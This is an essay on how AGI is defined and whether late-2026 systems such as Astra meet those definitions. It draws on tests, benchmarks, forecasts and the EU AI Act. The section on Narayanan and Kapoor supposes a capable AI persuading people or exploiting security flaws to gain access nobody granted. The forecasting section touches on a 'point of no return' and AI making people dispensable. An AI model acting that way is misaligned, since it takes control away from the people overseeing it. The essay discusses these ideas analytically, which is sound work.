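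On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Two look closer to being achieved than the rest. Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 showed that it can learn unfamiliar games, but those games are small grid puzzles, while the bet covers almost any video game. Astra has also formalized a major mathematical proof, but the bet requires an AI to do this for arbitrary proofs from the literature.

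### The case that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think the announcements of 2026 were years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already called language models AGIs in 2023, pointing out that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations.

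Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. In people, language is a separate faculty. Musser notes that people who lose it through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. But Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models have no clear separation between language and reasoning, so users can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. A model can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

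This is a good argument that language models aren't narrow. Deep Blue couldn't even receive a request for a poem, whereas a language model can attempt almost anything someone can describe. But attempting a task is a low standard, much like Wang's. The comparison with ENIAC also assumes that the models' faults were mainly of degree. ENIAC needed more speed and storage to do what later computers did. A model that can't remember anything new from one day to the next lacks an ability people have, and more speed wouldn't provide it.

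Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a more recent version of the case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. People don't meet most of those requirements either, yet nobody denies that they are generally intelligent.

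Chen and colleagues are right to reject these requirements. Their argument that current models have general ability is weaker, because it infers that ability from performance, as people do with one another, and Chollet's objection to that inference applies. The objection is less convincing for these models than it was for chess programs, because the models can do a much wider range of things. But they still fail simple questions, such as whether to walk to a car wash, so the inference remains risky.

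### Passing the Turing test

The evidence for an earlier arrival includes the Turing test, the best-known test in AI. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges can't tell which is the person.

Brockman told Stratechery that another part of Turing's paper had impressed him more. Turing thought nobody could write down all the rules for answering a judge's questions, so he suggested building a "child machine" that would learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments.

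Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at the University of California San Diego, ran the test in 2025 and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges were undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

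| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, because judges picked it over the real person more than 50% of the time. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would be picked about 50% of the time.

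This settled little about AGI because the score depended mainly on how well a system acted like a person, and systems with very different ranges of ability could get similar scores. ELIZA, which can do almost nothing except look for keywords and turn the user's statements into questions, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which could write software and explain contracts. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with the persona as without it, though its abilities were the same in both cases.

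Five minutes is also too short for a judge to learn much about a machine. Turing's judge may ask about anything, so an expert with a week could teach the machine a new card game on Monday and see how well it played on Friday. That would test generality much better, but a machine could still fail for being too capable, since multiplying large numbers instantly would show that it wasn't human. An AGI could therefore fail the Turing test, and a machine that isn't an AGI could pass the five-minute version.

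### How reliable an AGI must be

Several verdicts on Astra depend on how robust its abilities are. To measure something closely related, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before an AI's chance of completing it falls to a given level.

虎嗅 reports that GPT-6 can work on its own for 12 hours at 50% reliability, but for only about a tenth as long, 70 minutes, at 80% reliability.

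If those figures are task lengths of METR's kind, a simple curve gives an idea of what happens at higher standards. METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls with the length of the task *t* roughly as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *T* is the length at which the chance is 50%, and *β* (the Greek letter beta) determines how quickly it falls. Here *T* is 12 hours, and a success rate of 80% at 70 minutes makes *β* about 0.6.

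| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99% figure is especially doubtful because one badly worded task in a hundred would be enough to distort it. But the rows show how one person can think a model is able to do a day's work while another thinks nobody should trust the same model with 15 minutes of unchecked work.

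Most definitions of AGI don't specify a required success rate. A rate of 50% would satisfy Newell and Simon's definition. A definition that compares machines with people implies that machines must match people's success rate on the same task. That rate is well below 100% for long tasks, since skilled workers also abandon projects and make mistakes they don't notice.

The kind of failure matters too. A machine that confidently hands over a wrong tax return does more damage than an accountant with the same success rate, because an accountant who can't finish a return usually says so, and her client can go elsewhere. Astra seems to have improved at a related skill, noticing that a crucial fact is missing, which is part of what the any-context criterion requires. 虎嗅 describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older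 model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question.

Small errors can also accumulate when a machine works for months. A small San Francisco shop run by an AI lost about $62,000 in its first four months, according to 虎嗅. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests indiscriminately.

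The loss itself proves little, because many new shops lose money, and a human manager might have lost as much with the same rent and location. The mistakes are more informative. A language model would answer yes if asked whether a shop should pay its rent on time, but running the shop requires remembering the rent without a reminder and noticing that one more day off would leave nobody at the till. A test made up of separate questions would miss both failures. One shop doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do, but a definition based on real situations needs this kind of evidence.

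### Which system to judge

People who say that "GPT-6 is an AGI" may mean a model, a model with its harness, or everything a company has built. Which one they mean can change the verdict, even on a single test. Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

Stratechery's interviewer suggested that an AGI might have to learn continuously, and that writing notes has so far served as a substitute. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a memory is stored in the model's internal connections or in a file of notes, as long as the whole system learns and adapts as people would expect.

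Astra's notes don't fully do that job yet. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the games. But 虎嗅 points out that it discards these symbols after use and doesn't build on them in later tasks, whereas a person would normally remember a useful shorthand they had invented.

If evaluators judge the whole system, they should also keep it the same from one test to the next. OpenAI's release post gives the highest score Astra achieved on each test at any level of reasoning effort, so although each score is real, there may be no single configuration that achieved them all. To show that one system is general, evaluators would have to fix its settings, tools and instructions in advance and then give it every test. They could let the system choose how long to think, as people do, but they shouldn't choose for it after seeing the scores.

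Within days of the claims by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe the flow of fluids. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof. Astra then formalized it, rewriting it so that a computer could check each step. Crediting Astra with the discovery would mean counting another model's work, and the AGI Society warns that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

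A group of models can sometimes count as one system. If a user makes a single request and software chooses which model handles each part of it, the user is dealing with one machine with specialised components. But if engineers have to choose the model and carry results from one to another, they are supplying some of the intelligence. Neither OpenAI's charter nor the bet between Marcus and Brundage specifies whether separate models may count together. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system", which suggests that he doesn't see a collection of separate models as the goal.

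Judging an unreleased model is harder still. On October 6, OpenAI published many more mathematical results from an internal model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever method for mathematics with no generality. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not described the model's design, its training or how often it failed. The proofs show exceptional ability in mathematics, but their correctness is no evidence about whether the model could do other work, such as running a shop.

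### How the definitions apply

The table shows whether AI systems met each definition as of early December 2026, based on the best system for each kind of task. "Undecidable as stated" means the definition lacks something a tester would need, such as a threshold or a list of tasks.

| Definition or test | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acting well in every possible situation | No program can predict an opponent built to defeat it | Unmet, and impossible to meet |
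| Becoming competent in any kind of situation that people can learn to handle | Models still miss obvious constraints, and robots often fail in unfamiliar homes | Unmet |
| Matching a fully functional android | The best test in strangers' homes found a success rate of 56% | Unmet |
| Universal intelligence | The measure has no threshold and depends on the reference machine | Undecidable as stated |
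| Open-ended language ability, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued | Language models can attempt almost any task that someone can describe | Met by 2023 |
| The Turing test, in its five-minute form | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people | Met in 2025 |
| DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at this level | Met by 2023 |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Nobody has specified the tasks or how many a system must pass | Undecidable as stated |
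| Full marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57%, and newer models have no published score | Unmet when last scored, in 2025 |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | The best model completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and robots do little physical work reliably | Unmet, though "most" has no agreed unit |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Astra learned new games in fewer moves than the median person, but everyday physical skills remain hard for robots | Unmet if physical skills count, otherwise undecidable until someone specifies the skills |
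| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Marcus knew of no successes in September 2026 | Unmet |
| Crossing "most people's AGI threshold" | People use different thresholds, and Brockman named none | Undecidable as stated |

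## Whether one definition is needed at all

By late 2026, the same AI systems met some definitions of AGI and failed others, and under several definitions it was unclear whether they qualified. Some researchers conclude that the field should stop treating AGI as a goal. Others would keep the term to indicate a rough direction, or choose a separate definition for each purpose.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

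Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time. "Healthy" is an example, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that "intelligent" is another. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behavior is worth having, so a definition of AGI depends on someone's values.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find choices about what matters in definitions that look purely technical. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call unexplained because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Morris and colleagues did mention that robots lag behind other AI systems, which makes the omission convenient but doesn't show that physical skill matters less.

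A definition that depends on a value choice can still be useful. The threshold for high blood pressure depends on how much risk people will accept, but two nurses can still agree about whether a patient is above it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices a flaw, but they object that researchers present them as technical, which leaves the people AI will affect with no say in them.

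A larger group went further the next year. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they have the same goal.
- **Bad science:** a vague goal makes it hard to say which results would count against a claim.
- **Presumed value-neutrality:** researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones.
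- **Goal lottery:** researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, such as the money and prestige that come with a top benchmark score.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts.
- **Normalized exclusion:** a few companies with enormous computing power set the goals, without the affected communities or experts from other fields.

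The illusion of consensus is easy to find. Even within OpenAI, three leaders gave different answers in 2026 about whether the company had reached AGI. The evidence for some of the other traps is weaker. Companies would still chase benchmark scores and own most of the computing power if nobody used the word AGI, and the 2025 paper doesn't measure how much the word worsens these problems. One of its examples of exclusion, software that mistook Black people for gorillas, involved narrow image recognition rather than an attempt at AGI.

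The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. It also considers the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, and says that a better definition might avoid the traps. Its main answer is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, and unifying the field conflicts with pursuing many goals. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a single goal for AI research, but it doesn't help someone who wants a definition to check a company's claim.

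Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is a worthier aim than AGI, but it risks creating an even greater illusion of consensus, because almost everyone can accept it while disagreeing about what benefits people.

### Whether reaching AGI would change anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for giving AGI less attention. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably exploded and had immediate effects. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will take time.

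They think the effects will be slow because a new technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and laws have to adapt. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, but it transformed the economy because it lasted so long.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the dangers of AI. A system's capability is what it can do, while its power is what people allow it to change, and people can keep a very capable system under supervision. The distinction is useful, but a sufficiently capable system might persuade someone or find a security flaw and so gain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to keep such systems under adequate oversight.

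They also doubt that anyone could tell when AGI had arrived. A definition based on human-like thinking requires knowing what happens inside a machine, and one based on benchmarks rewards developers for beating the benchmarks. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, partly describes the world rather than the machine. For example, an AI, however capable, can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on people.

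The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 changed few lives for years, yet it was a milestone because witnesses could see that the aeroplane flew. The case against AGI as a milestone therefore depends mainly on whether people could recognise it, rather than on how soon it would affect them. The essay goes a little too far when it calls it a "category error" to test whether an isolated system can outperform workers. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects, where the worker needs only a brief and some files. The objection is much stronger for jobs that depend on colleagues, customers and permission to act.

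Greg Brockman's announcement in September 2026 fits the essay's prediction that a declaration of AGI would have no practical consequences. But a threshold can matter simply because people have agreed to act on it, as Microsoft and OpenAI once did in their contract.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept rapidly self-improving AI as one possible exception to gradual change. They want early warning of it, but point out that a machine could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. A government worried about self-improvement should therefore watch for that ability directly.

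### Keeping AGI as a direction

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Everyone knows which way to go from far away, and people can argue about the area's borders once they arrive.

Distance matters because the directions to two destinations diverge as a traveller gets closer. Suppose two towns are 100 kilometres apart and a driver is approaching the midpoint between them at a right angle to the line joining them. From 1,000 kilometres away, the directions to the towns differ by less than 6 degrees, so the driver can take the same road for either. From 50 kilometres away, they differ by 90 degrees, and at the midpoint they are opposite.

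Different definitions of AGI have similarly come to require different research. In 2005, almost any progress from narrow programs towards broader ones would have brought researchers closer to meeting every definition. In 2026, better robot hands would help a machine match a fictional android but would not raise its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten cognitive domains, whereas lasting memory would.

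Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has a similar picture of AGI but draws the opposite conclusion. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and the term was useful while AI was far from all of them. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time if it had improved evenly, but its abilities are so uneven that it may meet some long before others.

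The growing disagreement is better explained by AGI being close than by the concept never having made sense. If the concept were incoherent, people should disagree about machines of every kind. But almost everyone agrees that Deep Blue was not an AGI and that Data from *Star Trek* would be one, while people disagree about Astra. This is the pattern to expect if the concept has a blurred border and AI has reached it.

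But AI's closeness to the border only partly explains the disagreement. The founders of the field had no agreed definition in 2006, when AI was far from meeting any of the proposed ones, and Aguilera Briones notes that a survey from about that time collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. The disagreement began to matter as machines improved. People also disagree about what to measure, such as learning efficiency or paid work, as well as where to draw the border. AGI is probably best understood as a group of overlapping concepts, most of them coherent.

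Being close to AGI in this sense doesn't mean that AI systems will soon meet the remaining definitions. Toner points out that distance between concepts is different from distance in time. The last few abilities could take longer to develop than all the earlier ones.

Irving's comparison is a good defence of how people used the word "AGI" in the past, and the word can still distinguish broad AI from narrow AI. But Toner is right about plans and predictions. She describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing, although one means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious copy of the human brain. They can't usefully compare their forecasts until they stop saying "AGI".

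### A definition for each purpose

Toner advises naming the change that matters. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about lasting unemployment could talk about AI that adapts as well as people do. She suggests the term "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips, for discussing the possibility that people might become dispensable.

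Several established substitutes for AGI also measure different things.

| Term | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Effects on the economy and society | Nobody can confirm it until the effects have happened |
| High-level machine intelligence | Whether machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Many important effects may come earlier |
| Full automation of labour | The same comparison for whole occupations | People give very different dates for it |
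| Powerful AI | A list of abilities and means of acting | A system may have only some of them |

"Transformative AI" usually means AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more measurable version, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer then hires it. By his definition, AI is transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

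This specifies what "most" work means, which OpenAI's charter leaves open. But it also shifts the focus from an AI's effects to its ability. An AI could pass the test for half of all jobs before many employers had started using it, when the economy might have changed little.

High-level machine intelligence is a very demanding standard, since one task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to delay it. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this milestone will come after the events that deserve attention. The post also discusses the "point of no return", when people working to reduce AI risks lose the ability to do much about them. This is closer to what those people care about, but the post warns that they may lose that ability gradually, with no clear threshold.

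Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". His description includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch, as well as acting on the Internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. People can check each item on such a list. OpenAI's unreleased model met one when it proved the Navier–Stokes result, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the list mixes what a system can do with what people let it do. That is a problem for judging the system alone, but someone who wants to know how much it could change the world needs to know both.

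Substitutes for "AGI" can become vague too. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still useful for describing a direction because today's AI is far from it. If she is right about AGI, "superintelligence" will also become vague once AI gets closer to it.

### How wording changes forecasts

The clearest evidence that definitions matter comes from a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Slow deployment doesn't explain the gap, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Much of the gap must therefore come from how respondents understood the questions.

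Asking about the same definition in different ways can also shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years. That is about as much as experts' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it came 13 years closer. The forecast for full automation came 48 years closer over the same period, which suggests that the exact dates are not very reliable.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not end disagreement about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AI will reach a given level.

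Forecasters on the website Metaculus answer questions with much more specific conditions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single system will pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences using common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The conditions in a separate question about "general" AI include a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car.

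In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus question about weakly general AI was still open. The median forecast was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for general AI was more than three years later, on November 8, 2030.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has sometimes moved later even as models have improved. The Metaculus median was 2026 in early 2025, October 2027 that autumn, and June 2028 in mid-2026, before it moved back to September 2027. One possible reason is that the question requires someone to run particular tests on a single system, and developers have little reason to run some of them, such as showing that their latest model can play an old video game.

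Metaculus also gives a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters can't strictly be added, but the result shows how odd the labels can be. A machine could apparently count as superintelligent before it counted as "general", perhaps because it couldn't assemble the car, as the general AI question requires.

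### How European law manages without AGI

Toner jokes that instead of dropping the term "AGI" after ChatGPT appeared, people coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as if it were something completely different. The European Union's AI Act uses a version of that phrase, and the two terms do differ in law.

The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Companies that offer such models in the EU must, among other things, document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The definition doesn't mention human ability, so a model can qualify even if it is worse than people at most of what it does.

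"Significant" and "wide" are vague, so the European Commission's guidelines add a numerical threshold. As a rough guide, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much computing its training took, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", and its provider has further duties, including assessing and reducing the risks.

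The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its ability, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the higher threshold, and companies can argue that a model above it doesn't pose such risks. The main advantage of measuring computation is that a company can estimate it before training begins, so regulators don't have to wait for a decision on whether the finished model is an AGI.

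The European definition works because its purpose is limited to deciding who has which duties. It would be a poor test of whether machines have matched people, since many models that nobody considers AGI meet it easily.

### AGI as an essentially contested concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, even if nobody is confused. One person may judge a democracy mainly by its elections, and another by how far its citizens take part in government. They can agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about how democratic it is, because they value different parts of democracy.

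Gallie called these concepts "essentially contested". They express approval, have several parts that people can rank differently, and can be revised as circumstances change. The people who disagree also know that others use the concept differently, and they trace the concept back to an example whose authority they all accept. Their dispute therefore differs from a misunderstanding in which one person uses "bank" to mean the side of a river and another uses it to mean a place that holds money.

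Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of these features, but leaves open whether everyone shares an example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, although Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence doesn't depend on it. AGI fits less well in another respect, because disputes over the label are often about its consequences rather than the praise it carries. People usually want their own country to count as a democracy, whereas many people who expect AGI are afraid of it, and Microsoft once had a financial reason to deny that OpenAI had built one.

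The comparison still suggests that better machines alone won't end the dispute. Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, didn't end it.

Aguilera Briones therefore proposes a procedure for judging definitions instead of machines. An evaluator gives each definition a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria, and explains every mark. There is no total score, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement. Aguilera Briones gave these marks:

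| Definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the standard of comparison clear? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
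| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who decides whether a machine has met it, who gains from a particular verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who can change the rules. The evaluator does not score these facts, since a definition that benefits a company may still be sound, but the public has reason to know about the benefit.

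For example, Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could be true if AGI means beating people at a chosen set of tasks. It is false under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires ability in all ten domains. Because the speaker has chosen the tasks, the claim is less demanding than the comparison with an educated adult makes it sound.

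This is better than arguing about the word, because it shows the speaker what to specify. The marks are less convincing. Chollet's definition gets a "high" mark for testability because of the ARC puzzles and games, but ARC Prize said that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and gave all the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would agree. Of the table's 25 marks, 13 are "partial", 8 are "high" and 4 are "low". Even two people assigning marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 10 of the 25. Independent evaluators would have to agree much more often than that before the marks could support a public decision.

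Most of the questions about interests and authority have factual answers, so they are useful even without reliable marks. For Brockman's September 2026 claim, an evaluator could record OpenAI's interest in the verdict but not who wrote the definition, because Brockman had not given one.
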